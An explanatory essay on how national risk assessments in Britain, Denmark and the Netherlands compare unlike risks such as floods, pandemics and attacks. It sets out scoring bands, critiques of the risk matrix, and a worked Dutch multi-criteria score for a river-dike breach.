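# Can national risk assessments that combine unlike risks guide decisions?

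## What a national risk assessment is and how it compares unlike risks

A national risk assessment is a government's periodic comparison of the major threats and hazards facing the country, usually by likelihood and impact. Floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks, power failures and outbreaks of animal disease typically all appear in it. A ministry or a civil protection agency compiles it, with help from other departments, intelligence services and outside experts. Many governments also publish a version for a wider readership, the national risk register, often with sensitive detail removed. The main purpose is emergency planning: officials want to know what could go wrong on a scale beyond the daily work of the emergency services, and what they should have ready. (Governments also publish national risk assessments of money laundering, which bear the same name and are a different exercise.)

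Britain and Denmark, for example, have taken nearly opposite positions on how far such a comparison should go.

The British government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and derives its public register from it. The current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (UK Government, 2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and is meant for businesses, voluntary organisations and others who plan for emergencies. It contains 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026). Local resilience forums bring together the emergency services and other responders in each area. These forums and government departments use the classified assessment to write response plans and build capabilities, according to *Building resilience*, the Royal Academy of Engineering's review of the British method.

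Denmark's current national risk assessment is *Nationalt Risikobillede 2025* ("national risk picture"), published in April 2025 by Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed, the state agency for societal security. This fourth edition covers 16 types of incident, two more than the Danish Emergency Management Agency's *National Risk Profile 2022* (2022). Denmark produces the assessment partly for its own planners and partly because European Union civil protection rules require member states to develop such assessments.

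### From a list of threats to a published picture

British officials chose which risks to include in an older edition of the UK's national risk assessment using criteria set out in the Cabinet Office's internal method, an extract of which was published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). As a rule, a hazard needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year. An attack could qualify if there was credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out, and that the country was vulnerable to it. Officials left out a risk if its impact resembled that of a more likely one, or if they had too little evidence to assess it. The resulting list is a sample of kinds of emergency, and the British government does not claim that it is complete.

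The Danish criteria are similar. An incident must be limited in time and space, do serious and immediate harm inside Denmark, require coordination above the local level, and be plausible within five years. The agency excludes threats to humanity's existence, such as a supervolcano eruption, because it believes nobody could prevent or manage them and that emergency planning for them is therefore pointless. Both countries also treat slow-moving dangers separately. Denmark describes climate change as a background condition that worsens other incidents. Britain has another analysis for what it calls chronic risks, including climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of artificial intelligence.

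Each risk then needs a scenario, since "flood" or "pandemic" covers everything from a nuisance to a disaster. Britain uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is a severe but plausible version of the risk, and officials score it to represent the whole risk. According to the internal method, the assessment might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The department responsible for the risk writes the scenario with experts. The content of the scenario still matters a good deal. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario described an influenza-like illness, while the 2026 edition assumes an unknown pathogen, "disease X", that gives symptoms to up to half the population. Officials write several scenarios when versions of a risk would differ greatly in their effects, so coastal, river and surface-water floods each have their own.

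Next, officials estimate how likely the scenario is to occur at least once in a set period. The British period is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats can change much faster. For a storm or an industrial accident, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, assessors weigh the intent of possible attackers against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and turn that judgement into a percentage, as the Cabinet Office explains in *Risk assessment methodology*, its page on the 2023 edition. The percentages for both kinds of risk go into the same five bands, despite the different periods. An attack with a 12% chance over two years falls in band 4, but if the rate stayed constant, its chance over five years would be about 27%, which is band 5.

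The Danish agency gives no probabilities because, it says, the likelihood of specific events varies too much within each type of incident. Its analysts rate each type by how often it occurs, how long it lasts, how large an area it affects and how much warning there is.

The British method scores impact from 0 to 5 on each of seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour (including public outrage), essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the previous edition, published some of the bands used for these scores, shown here beside the bands for likelihood.

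| Score | Likelihood in the period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | over 1,000 | tens of billions |

The scores form an ordinal scale, which means they rank impacts but do not show how much larger one is than another. Each band begins about five times higher than the one below, so a death toll in band 4 is roughly 25 times one in band 2. The government chose steps of this kind so that very small and very large quantities would fit on one chart. The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an accident that kills 1,500 people and a pandemic that kills 150,000 both score 5 on that indicator.

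Then comes aggregation, the combining of estimates into one score, ranking or overall picture. British officials combine the scores for the separate dimensions into a single impact score. How they do so is less clear. The Cabinet Office's method page gives no formula and no weights, while the 2026 guide describes the score as driven by the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions, which suggests that the worst harm counts for more than the average. (The Dutch have done this step with explicit weights.)

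An assessment could also combine likelihood and impact into one number. The textbook measure is expected loss, which multiplies the probability of each possible outcome by the size of its loss and adds the results. For example, if an imaginary river had a 10% chance over five years of a flood costing £500 million and a 2% chance of one costing £5 billion, its expected loss would be 0.10 × £500 million + 0.02 × £5 billion, or £150 million. The published British method instead keeps one severe scenario, here the £5 billion flood, and scores its likelihood and impact separately.

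Those two scores determine the risk's cell on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands on one axis and impact bands on the other. The format has faults even when the scores are sound. The 2026 guide puts a future pandemic in likelihood band 4 and impact band 5, making it one of the most serious risks listed. Officials also give each score a confidence rating and show the uncertainty as lines around the risk's point on its summary page.

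Denmark's Styrelsen for Samfundssikkerhed states that it does not regard risk as a product of probability and consequence that would yield one value for a ranking. Its overview figure lists 16 incident types by theme and gives each two bars, one on either side of a central line. One bar shows how challenging the incident's features are, and the other shows its consequences for life, health, the environment, the economy, property and the functions on which society depends. The agency warns that bars of equal length do not necessarily mean equal risks. The figure still involves some aggregation, because it is based partly on realistic worst cases and partly on weighted averages, and readers may be tempted to rank the incidents by bar length despite the warning.

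In its public risk register, the British government merges some of its most sensitive risks into groups and places each group on the matrix at the average of its members' scores. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an entry such as "conventional attacks on infrastructure" covers several similar scenarios or a mixture of mild and severe ones.

### Four ways in which the risks are unlike

This procedure represents a pandemic and a failed gas pipeline as numbers on the same grid. Critics object that these numbers stand for heterogeneous variables, meaning quantities that differ in unit, kind of harm, quality of evidence or the setting in which they apply. It is useful to consider these differences separately because resolving one may not resolve the others.

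Units are the most visible difference. Officials count deaths in persons, economic damage in pounds and a water failure in households and days without supply. Common bands get round this by giving certain amounts the same score. If equal scores count equally, the bands therefore imply an exchange rate, which can be worked out from the table. At the bottom of band 1, £1 million scores the same as one death. At the bottom of band 4, £1 billion scores the same as 201 deaths, or about £5 million per death, and at the bottom of band 5 the rate is about £10 million per death. The rate rises because the cost bands grow tenfold at each step and the bands for deaths only about fivefold. Perhaps nobody intended this, and it may do little harm in practice because the bands are so coarse, but it shows that choosing a scale can settle a question of value without anyone having argued for the answer.

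Even if somebody settled the exchange rates between harms, the harms would still differ in kind. A heatwave kills people, many of them already frail, whereas an oil spill in Danish waters may kill nobody but foul the sea for years. A government can express both in money or in points, but a citizen may reasonably object that the two losses fall on different victims and create different duties. Narrower assessments face the same difficulty. The UK Government's separate *Health security risk assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) scores only health hazards, using a similar method, and it still has to weigh effects on health against effects on the economy and wider society.

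The quality of evidence varies from one risk to the next. Britain has long records of river levels and rainfall, but for a new type of terrorist attack its analysts have intelligence about intentions, which may be wrong or may change within a month. The resulting percentages don't show this difference. The Danish agency uses a mainly qualitative method partly because good figures are scarce for rare events and their quality varies between incident types, which makes comparison harder. The British confidence ratings are meant to show, separately from each estimate, how good the evidence behind it is, which specialists call strength of knowledge.

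The 2025 register put "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" in the lowest impact band, and the 2026 register puts it in the highest. On the cost scale, that is a move from millions of pounds to tens of billions. The UK Government attributes the change to further analysis, which pointed to much worse effects on essential services than officials had expected. The risk's position looked firm on the 2025 matrix, and a planner had to turn to the risk's own page to learn how certain it was.

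The last difference is the setting, because the same storm does different damage in different places. On a low-lying coast with a large city behind it, a storm surge may flood tens of thousands of homes and cut the power to hospitals, while on a high, thinly settled coast the storm may bring down some trees. An impact score therefore applies to the place where the scenario is set. The internal British method included the caveat that a scenario set in London might have a different likelihood and impact elsewhere. Impact also depends on residents' wealth and health, since people who rent, are poor or cannot easily move find it harder to protect their home or leave it.

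Local bodies therefore place the risks again for themselves. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), for instance, uses the national likelihood bands and places the risks according to the forum's own judgement for one English county. The Danes go further and make it a principle that rankings depend on context. They write that any of the 16 incident types could be the worst for one organisation or another, and they invite readers to make their own ranking based on their exposure and their existing plans and capacities.

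### Three decisions an assessment might serve

Whether these differences make a national risk assessment unusable depends on what it is used for. It might inform at least three quite different decisions, and much of the disagreement over such assessments comes from treating those decisions as one.

One is to divide a budget between risks. A finance ministry with £1 billion to spend on flood walls, vaccine research and spare parts for the electricity grid needs a full ranking, in which every risk has a place relative to every other, because money spent on one is not available for the rest. It also needs to know how much danger each pound would remove. Neither the order of the risks nor their sizes show this, since the largest risk may be one that money can hardly reduce. Neither running example supplies this information. The Danish agency says that its document does not analyse national capacity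 or identify specific needs for prevention; that task falls to ministers, regions and municipalities.

The British rules for selecting risks can also make a type of harm look less likely than it is. Officials prefer one scenario that can represent many, and leave out risks whose effects resemble those of a likelier one. This is a reasonable way to keep the list short, but ten separate dangers that would each cause a similar blackout may then appear as one entry with the likelihood of a single scenario. Anyone who allocated money by position on the matrix would then give blackouts too little.

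The same rules also make good sense when the decision is to build capacities that help in many emergencies. A hospital needs spare beds after a train crash, a bombing or an epidemic. A town without running water needs tankers whether a pump failed or a hacker stopped it. The planner needs a list of shared consequences and some idea of how large each might be. The order of the risks and the exchange rate between deaths and pounds hardly matter. The UK Government says this is its main way of planning. It uses the assessment to find common consequences, such as mass casualties, contaminated ground or the loss of a critical service, and develops capabilities to meet them whatever the cause.

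Even so, the matrix has played some part in British planning. The older internal method divided it into coloured zones. Risks in the red zone were likely to need their own plans, while officials could deal with the others more generically, leaving some to case-by-case judgement. Sorting risks into zones requires much less precise scores than setting a budget does. An error in a risk's exact position matters little if the risk is still in the right zone, but an error as large as the one over drinking water would put it in the wrong zone.

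A government may also have to decide whether to permit a particular activity, such as a laboratory's work with a dangerous pathogen or the opening of a chemical plant beside a town. For this it needs a limit, a level of risk above which it refuses permission or demands more safeguards. The 2025 register places an accidental release of a hazardous pathogen from a laboratory in the second-lowest impact band. A regulator can use that position to compare the scenario with a rail accident or a drought, but not to judge whether a particular laboratory is safe enough. If droughts grew worse, the laboratory accident could fall in the ranking without the laboratory becoming any safer. A licensing decision also depends on benefits, such as the vaccines that the research may yield, and the British internal method expressly excluded the opportunities that come with a risk.

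## The case that one ranking of unlike risks misleads

The Dutch government covers accidents, natural disasters and deliberate attacks in a single assessment. NCTV's *National Risk Assessment* (2019), a report from the Dutch coordinator for security and counterterrorism, says that readers can compare these risks because analysts assess them all in the same way. Critics reply that using the same method does not by itself make the risks comparable. A school can mark both Latin and swimming out of ten, but a seven in each does not show that a pupil swims as well as she translates.

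The critics come from decision research, military strategy and the study of security politics. They agree on much of what is wrong but less on what to do about it.

### Vlek's evaluation of the Dutch method

Vlek (2013), in *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?*, examined each component of the Dutch method and added that its weaknesses were not unique to it. Until 2014, the Dutch analysed several threats each year as scenarios, according to *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse*, a later report by Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, the network of experts responsible. The reports have since changed in name and format, but Nas (2019) considers the central principles unchanged. Nas's master's thesis, *Van Vitaal Belang*, retraces Vlek's argument and applies it to vital infrastructure.

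The Dutch followed much the same steps as the British, from scenarios to a risk diagram, and then used the diagram to decide which capabilities to strengthen.

The scenarios can contain errors before anyone scores them. Vlek warned of false positives, which arise when experts overstate how likely or how harmful an event is. Nas reports that experts have a motive to exaggerate a danger if they expect a high score to bring money into their field, and a motive to play it down if they want to spare their employer trouble or expense. Non-experts might catch some of these errors, but Vlek found that the method did not involve them enough.

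The designers knew that this step was difficult. An article in the Magazine nationale veiligheid en crisisbeheersing (2009) reported that the number of scenarios had grown from 13 to 33 in two rounds and that good ones were hard to write, partly because writers have to choose how severe to make the event. That choice largely determines the impact score, but writers make it before the scoring and without a formula.

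To assess impact, the Dutch used multi-criteria analysis, which scores each option on several criteria and combines the scores, usually with weights. The ten criteria covered interests as different as territory, the economy, nature and political stability. Vlek called this evaluation rigid. The same criteria apply to a flood and to a cyber conflict, whether or not they capture what is bad about each event.

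Some of these interests are hard to measure, so officials have to decide what counts as a unit. Under a related Dutch rule, a service can qualify as vital infrastructure if its failure would cause more than 100,000 people emotional problems or serious difficulty in surviving. Nas remarks that, with a little imagination, a cup final between Ajax and Feyenoord would qualify, since the losing club probably has more than 100,000 disappointed fans.

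The likelihood scores mix statistical records with expert judgement. Vlek objected to this and doubted that other experts could easily reproduce the figures. Quieter panel members may go along with dominant ones, and outsiders cannot check calculations that the experts make only in their heads. In *What Can We Learn from the Evaluation of the Dutch National Risk Assessment?*, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and Bökkerink (2013) replied for the Dutch designers, whose main safeguard is to bring together a varied group of experts. Vlek did not believe that experts could validate one another this way, and he wanted outsiders to do it. He has a point, since a varied group corrects only errors that its members do not share.

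All these judgements end up in the risk diagram, where Vlek saw a "forced comparison of divergent risk scenarios". The Dutch government reported that the 2010 edition, for example, had six new scenarios: a cyber conflict, a food shortage, a geopolitical struggle over minerals, a rail accident, an accident at sea and the failure of an internet exchange. The cabinet announced extra effort based on the assessment.

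Vlek also thought that the method only partly applied its own definition of risk as probability times effect. If risk is that product, a 10% chance of losing €100 million and a 0.1% chance of losing €10 billion are equal risks, because the expected loss is €10 million in each case. Under any other definition, readers need a different rule for weighing a remote catastrophe against a fairly common accident. If a diagram shows only the probability and effect scores, readers have to decide for themselves how to combine them.

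Vlek also found no clear rule for using the diagram to decide when a risk is acceptable or when the government should pay for more safety. Without such a rule, Nas argues, officials keep trying to reduce risks, however low they already are, and nobody has to compare the cost of a measure with the safety it provides. Another weakness, according to Vlek, is that the method leaves out the benefits that come with a risk, such as trade through a dangerous port.

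His most far-reaching worry is that experts may pre-empt political judgements. They choose the scenarios, criteria and scores, so much of what ministers ought to decide may already be settled by the time they see the diagram. A minister can reject the ranking as a whole, but she would have to examine how it was built to discover that it gives little weight to damage to nature.

Vlek recommended external review and validation of all the major components. The Cabinet Office later commissioned such a review of Britain's method, from the Royal Academy of Engineering in 2021. Some components are easier to validate than others. Analysts can compare a flood frequency with the records, but no record shows how many ruined hectares are as bad as one death. Vlek also suggested a broader, "more transactional" concept of risk, which presumably treats a risk as part of an exchange in which somebody accepts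 a danger in return for a benefit.

### Adversaries who react

From 2010 Britain based its five-yearly national security strategies on a public National Security Risk Assessment, a short list that sorted threats into tiers by likelihood and impact. This exercise later merged with the one for civil emergencies to form the classified assessment behind today's register. In *The flawed promise of national security risk assessment*, Blagden (2018) drew nine lessons from the earlier assessment's limitations. He does not reject the basic idea, and he calls trading severity against likelihood a valuable heuristic.

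The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) asked Blagden which of the nine flaws mattered most, and he began with politicians' incentives. Politicians do not want a published list to miss the next disaster, so they add entries or widen the old ones. The 2015 edition had a category for "instability overseas", which could mean almost anything. Blagden counted 15 categories in the 2010 edition, 20 in 2015 and 38 in 2020, and the current edition has more than twice as many as the 2020 one. Compilers who list so many risks can't be accused of overlooking much, but they have given up setting priorities.

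Publishing an assessment also makes governments tactful. The 2010 assessment named no hostile country. Blagden connects this omission with a habit of describing Russia and China only as diplomatic and commercial partners, and with the shock in Whitehall when Russia acted against Ukraine.

Blagden told the committee that broad categories hide large differences. "Terrorism" covers both the murder of a single soldier, Lee Rigby, in London in 2013 and a hypothetical attack many times worse than that of 11 September 2001. Narrower scenarios help with this but make the list longer. Categories also interact, since a cyberattack is a means of causing other harms. They differ in kind too, and Blagden called them "apples and elephants". War is a state of relations between countries, while public disorder is a danger from the people whom the government wants to protect.

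He also asked why a chemical, biological or nuclear attack sat in a lower tier than war, when it is the worst thing a war could bring. The order need not be a mistake, because a war that includes such an attack is less likely than war in general. But unless the assessment states whether the entry for war already includes these attacks, readers may count the same deaths twice or not at all.

In his evidence for the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defending Global Britain in a competitive age* (2021), Blagden welcomed the 2020 register's use of a scale on which each step multiplies the harm. The 2015 diagram had placed flooding and nuclear war on a linear scale. The newer scale can represent large differences in the size of harms, but it does not make different kinds of harm comparable.

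Likelihood is harder to estimate when the threat is an adversary. A flood wall doesn't change how much rain falls, but a terrorist or a hostile state may consider a target's defences before attacking. Suppose that analysts correctly put the chance of an attack over two years at 8% for an airport and 2% for a railway station. The government spends its money on protecting the airport, so the attackers turn to the station. The chance of an attack falls to 2% at the airport and rises to 7% at the station. The government's spending has made both estimates wrong, and if at most one attack would occur, it has reduced the total chance only from 10% to 9%.

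Deterrence creates the opposite problem. An invasion may be unlikely because the country has an army, and analysts estimate its probability at the present level of defence. A finance minister considering cuts to the army needs to know the probability at the reduced level, which may be much higher. If she takes the low estimate to mean that the danger is small, she may cut the forces that were deterring an attack.

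Defences can also provoke other states. Patrick Porter, a professor of international security who gave evidence beside Blagden, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that governments tend to think of threats as coming from somewhere else. Britain may send ships to a distant region to prevent disorder, and other states may see them as hostile. Blagden had given the Lords the example of the plan to send an aircraft carrier group into waters that China regards as its own. He said it might be the right decision, but it carried risks that would arise from British policy.

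Britain assesses malicious acts over a shorter period, but this only partly solves the problem because it does not show what the adversary will do after the next round of spending. Analysts would have to estimate the likely response to each defence the government might choose, and those estimates would not fit in one cell of a matrix. This is a reason not to place storms and attacks on the same likelihood axis, though likelihood can still be used for storms. The two percentages mean different things to someone deciding where to spend.

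Before the 2015 defence review, the Commons Defence Committee had already criticised the tiered method for assuming that anyone can reliably predict which potential threats will become actual ones, as Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment 'flawed'* reported. Suzanne Raine, who had worked in Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, suggested to the Lords committee that terrorism may rank high because a dedicated body watches it continuously and warns of small changes. Other threats might rank higher if someone watched them as closely.

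Blagden told the Lords that governments call the future uncertain but then act as if they knew what it would bring. He sees a practical danger in this misplaced confidence, because it seems to justify small stocks of fuel, ammunition and spare parts. He wants a prominent warning on the register's front page that it cannot predict the future. He also wants ministers to state their aims and stand by their priorities, accepting that they might be wrong. He would still publish the register so that citizens can debate it.

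### Experts, ministers and citizens

Blagden's wish for ministers to take responsibility for the choices leads to a wider political objection. Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty (2012), in *National risk registers*, studied the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments and wrote of "security scientism", roughly, passing off political choices about security as scientific findings. Lidén (2021), in *National Risk Assessments*, summarises their argument as a claim that governments present the assessments as objective and gloss over the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainties behind them. The result is a form of paternalism in which officials claim protection "on behalf of the civil population, but not by the civil population".

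Scenarios can contain political judgments, as in the case of terrorism. Lidén points out that people, including experts, disagree about whether to treat it as a matter of war, crime, religion, mental health, poverty or the internet. Each description suggests different measures. An analyst who writes a scenario about an attack on a crowded place must adopt one of these descriptions or leave out the causes, and a reader who sees only a point on a diagram cannot tell that the analyst made this choice.

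*A better foundation for national security* (Lidén, 2022) turned the criticism into two tests. The first is epistemic reliability, which is whether there are good grounds for trusting the results as knowledge, and the second is political representation, which is whether the assessment reflects the people in whose name the government will act. An assessment can do well on one and badly on the other. Engineers and epidemiologists might estimate every loss correctly but give little weight to something that most citizens care about. An assembly of citizens that represents the country faithfully might still badly misjudge the chance of a pandemic.

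Lidén applied the tests to Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland. He found the assessments convincing as correctives to the way politicians and civil society see risks, but not reliable or representative enough to set the scope and priorities of national security policy as a whole. The pandemic supports the first finding, because several European assessments, including those of Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Denmark, had named a pandemic as the most serious type of risk while public attention was on terrorism. This is only one success, and Covid-19 made it conspicuous, but it suggests that the assessments contained some information.

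*Nordic Noir* (Lidén, 2021), written for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), argues that the Nordic countries' criteria for selecting risks draw attention to possible crises without a global or long-term perspective, which makes the region look bleaker than it otherwise might. Denmark, for example, includes only incidents that are limited in time and do their harm inside the country. Such reservations matter more as governments give the assessments a larger role. Norway wants its assessment to change how decision-makers think about risk (Lidén, 2021), and Finland has built its assessment into its security strategy.

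The two tests can also conflict. An assessment corrects public opinion partly because its compilers do not simply follow it, and a version that mirrored voters' fears more closely might have put terrorism above pandemics. One way to resolve this is for experts to estimate the losses and elected ministers to decide how much each kind of loss should count. Blagden described such a decision to the Commons committee. The British public wants to be both rich and secure, and trade with China may serve one aim at the expense of the other. He thought no official, however brilliant, could settle this by improving the machinery of government, because only elected ministers have a mandate for the choice and have to face the voters afterwards.

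### The argument in five premises

None of these critics sets out the whole argument, but their objections fit together as follows.

1. Deaths, lost money, polluted coasts and loss of trust have no common unit. (Logical: a claim about what these quantities are.)
2. The weights that put them on one scale are therefore value judgements. (Logical.)
3. The right values depend on context, that is, on the place, the organisation and the decision. (Partly empirical, since it matters how much they vary.)
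4. The total therefore has no meaning for a given decision-maker. (Logical: an inference from the claims above it.)
5. Decision-makers therefore ignore the total or misuse it. (Empirical.)

The claim that a ranking depends on the weights given to different harms is hard to dispute. Suppose an epidemic kills 600 people and costs £1 billion, and a blackout kills 20 and costs £4 billion. The epidemic is worse only for someone who values preventing a death at more than about £5.2 million. A government could not determine which value to use by collecting better data on epidemics and blackouts.

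A total that a minister has worked out with her own weights, for her own country, means something to her, so it is too strong to conclude that the total has no meaning. The earlier claims imply only that it has no meaning apart from those weights and that setting, so another user cannot simply adopt it. This would matter less if nearly all reasonable weights gave the same order, because a mayor and a minister could then use one list despite their different values. Only tests of how often the order changes under different weights can show whether this is the case.

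The last step is a prediction about behaviour, and it does not follow from the earlier steps. Ministers may ignore a sound figure because it arrives late or is unwelcome, and they may find a crude one useful. Testing the prediction requires evidence of what officials do with the reports.

People and governments constantly trade off unlike goods, which is a direct reply to the claim that the harms have no common unit. Someone who accepts a better-paid job with a longer drive gives up time and a little safety for money. The Dutch have set flood standards largely by minimising the combined cost of flood defences and expected future losses, a calculation that puts a price on lives. Health services turn down some treatments to pay for others. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* observes that budgets can never match the whole range of possible risks. A government that refuses to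 compare risks will therefore still divide its money between them, and that division will imply unexamined judgments about how much each harm matters relative to the others.

Some of the critics accept this. Nas thinks painful choices about the limited means for saving lives are unavoidable, and he wants more calculation. He would use cost-benefit analysis, treat a person's one-in-a-million chance of dying in a year as negligible, and leave the distribution of risks to democratic decision. His objection to the Dutch method is that its makers compare risks badly.

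The reply therefore refutes the claim that nobody can compare unlike harms, but not the weaker claim that the harms have no common unit until somebody supplies one. Critics can also point out that the examples all concern a choice between options. The engineer compares a higher dike with the existing one, on a particular stretch of river and at a known cost, and the person with the job offer can look at both jobs. A national ranking places floods above or below pandemics before anyone has proposed action on either. People may be quite good at trading one good for another when they know the options, yet have no stable rate at which they would trade them in general.

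## The case for putting all risks on one scale

A government that divides its money without comparing risks can lose lives it could have saved at no extra cost. In an invented example, one ministry spends €20 million on dikes for each life it expects to save, while another turns down isolation wards that would save a life for every €1 million. Moving €20 million from dikes to wards would save 19 more people. Nobody intends this loss, and it is likely to go unnoticed until the two programmes are compared on one scale.

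Defenders of national risk assessments think governments compare unlike risks whether or not they write the comparison down. Without a written method, a government may base its spending on last year's budget, the latest disaster or the wishes of the most persuasive minister. Those choices also give some harms more weight than others, but outsiders can't look up the weights. Written weights may be just as arbitrary at first, but a critic can find the number that produced an odd result and argue for a different one.

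Officials who use one method for all risks can repeat the same mistake across the whole budget, whereas ministries that judge separately at least make different mistakes. Making the method explicit helps only if people inspect it and those responsible for it then correct it. The Dutch published enough of their method for outsiders to try to inspect it.

### From national interests to one score

The Dutch government approved a national safety and security strategy based on multi-criteria analysis in 2007, as Pruyt and Wijnmalen (2010) explain in *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands*. Van der Horst, Pruyt, Wijnmalen and colleagues set out the scoring rules in *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities* (2012), a practical guide for the officials and experts who took part.

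The method starts from the interests the state wants to protect. In 2012 there were five, which the designers divided into ten impact criteria. Later editions added to the list.

| National interest | Impact criteria in 2012 | Additions by 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial security | loss of territory or its use; damage to the country's international position | digital domain; territory of allies |
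| Physical safety | deaths; serious injuries and chronic illness; lack of basic needs | none |
| Economic security | costs or loss of economic vitality, whichever scores higher | costs and vitality became separate criteria |
| Ecological security | long-term damage to nature and the environment | none |
| Social and political stability | disruption of daily life; violation of the democratic system; public fear, anger and unrest | none |
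| International legal order | not yet an interest | sovereignty; human rights; financial and economic systems; multilateral institutions |

Experts assess each scenario against each criterion, and the chair of their working group converts the result into a letter from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). For deaths, A means fewer than 10 and each further letter starts ten times higher, so E means more than 10,000. For costs, A means less than €50 million and E more than €50 billion. Other criteria need a grid. The letter for lost territory depends on the area's size and how long people cannot use it, and is adjusted by one letter if the area is very thinly or very densely populated. The letter for the country's international position depends on how many kinds of hostile reaction occur abroad, such as demonstrations, expulsions of diplomats and trade boycotts.

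The experts give a most likely value with a lower and an upper limit, and can use the limits to record disagreements among themselves. If a criterion cannot apply to a scenario, they mark it X and leave it out. A riot in which nobody dies still gets an A for deaths, because somebody could have died.

Letters have an order but no size, so the analysts cannot add them until each letter stands for a number. In the standard version the value triples at every step. If A is 1, then B is 3, C is 9, D is 27 and E is 81. The combined score is a weighted sum:

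V = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + ... + wn·vn, with w1 + w2 + ... + wn = 1

Here v1 is the value of the letter on the first criterion, w1 is the weight of that criterion, and n is the number of criteria. Standard practice is to give every criterion the same weight, which was 1/10 in 2012. An event with an A on every criterion then scores 1, and an event with an E on every criterion scores 81.

The analysts estimate likelihood separately from this sum, over five years and also in five classes. For accidents and natural hazards, the classes are percentages that rise tenfold from one class to the next, while for deliberate acts they are descriptions. The middle likelihood class therefore includes both floods with a 0.5% to 5% chance and attacks that are conceivable but for which there are no concrete indications. The analysts move an attack down one class if the target is well protected and up one class if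 it is poorly protected.

The risk diagram plots V against likelihood. Van der Horst and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to the classes than to exact positions. They call the diagram only one factor in setting priorities, alongside political motives and the ease of reducing a risk. Afterwards, a working group looking for gaps in the country's capabilities should return to the separate letters and examine every criterion on which the scenario scored D or E.

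### A river flood taken through the steps

The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, published the *National Risk Profile 2016* (2016), which the analysts' network compiled. It includes a breach of the dike along the river Lek near Nieuwegein. The dike is weak even at low water levels and fails soon after the authorities decide to evacuate, so hardly anyone gets out in time. The analysts used calculations of how often dikes in the area fail to put the chance at between 1 in 500 and 1 in 100 per year, or roughly 1% to 5% over five years. They class this as "somewhat likely".

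The table shows the effects that RIVM describes, with letters from the 2012 conversion tables. The analysts had revised some criteria by 2016, so some of their own letters may differ.

| Criterion | Effect of the flood | Letter | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 600 km² unusable for more than six months | D | 27 |
| Deaths | 326 to 625 | C | 9 |
| Serious injury and illness | several hundred people | C | 9 |
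| Lack of basic needs | over 100,000 people without water and food for several days | C | 9 |
| Costs | €12 billion | D | 27 |
| Daily life | 325,000 people affected | E | 81 |
| Five other criteria | no figures | A (assumed) | 1 each |

The letter for territory needs no correction because the flooded land has about 540 affected residents per square kilometre, which is in the middle range. The E for daily life assumes that the disruption lasts at least a month, which seems safe if people cannot use the land for half a year. The five remaining criteria are the country's international position, economic vitality, nature, the democratic system and societal impact, for which the scenario mentions only temporary unrest.

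In 2016 there were eleven criteria, because the analysts had split the economic one in two. Each weight is therefore 1/11:

V = (27 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 5 × 1) / 11 = 167 / 11 ≈ 15.2

If the five assumed letters were C instead of A, the score would be 18.8. Either way, it lies between the scores of an event rated C on everything (9) and one rated D on everything (27). This fits the published result, in which the river flood is one of five scenarios out of 30 whose total impact stands out above the rest. The others are a flood from the sea, a severe influenza pandemic, a long power failure with its knock-on effects, and a nuclear disaster in the Netherlands. Many of the remaining scenarios fall in the class "serious", so the method separates a few very bad events from the others but hardly ranks those in the middle.

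The E for daily life supplies almost half of the score, while several hundred deaths supply about a twentieth. Analysts can use the formula to score a scenario with and without a proposed measure, which partly answers the complaint that risks are ranked before anyone has proposed a measure. If better warning brought the deaths below 100, the letter for deaths would fall from C to B and the numerator would fall by 6. If the authorities restored daily life within a month, the letter for daily life would fall from E to D and the numerator would fall by 54. Under the formula, a quicker return to normal life therefore counts nine times as much as saving a few hundred people.

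Few ministers would defend that in parliament. A defender of explicit methods would still find the example encouraging, because anyone with the tables can find the result in a few minutes and ask for a different scale. If the same preference were implicit in the budgets of several ministries, it might take years to find. But a minister who looks only at the diagram sees a dot near the top and has no reason to suspect that deaths contribute so little to its height.

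### What the formula assumes

A weighted sum combines harms soundly only if how bad a loss is on one criterion does not depend on the losses on the others. Large disasters often break this condition. A week without tap water may be deadly when hospitals are full of wounded people, but only a nuisance when they are half empty. The formula adds the same amount in both cases, so it probably understates events in which many things fail at once.

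Overlap between criteria has the opposite effect. The Dutch costs include medical care and payments after a death, so each death counts once under deaths and again, to a small extent, under costs. Many of the residents who have no drinking water after the dike breaks are also among those whose daily life has stopped. A disaster whose effects fall under several criteria therefore scores higher than an equally bad one whose effects fall under only one.

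The formula also assumes that each weight expresses a trade-off over the stated range of its scale. Equal weights for deaths and costs mean that going from A to E on deaths is as bad as going from A to E on costs, not that lives and money matter equally. At the start of E, 10,000 deaths then count as much as €50 billion, which implies a price of €5 million per death. The price is the same at the start of D, with 1,000 deaths and €5 billion, and at the starts of C and B. In this respect the Dutch bands are more consistent than the British ones, where the implied price rises with the band.

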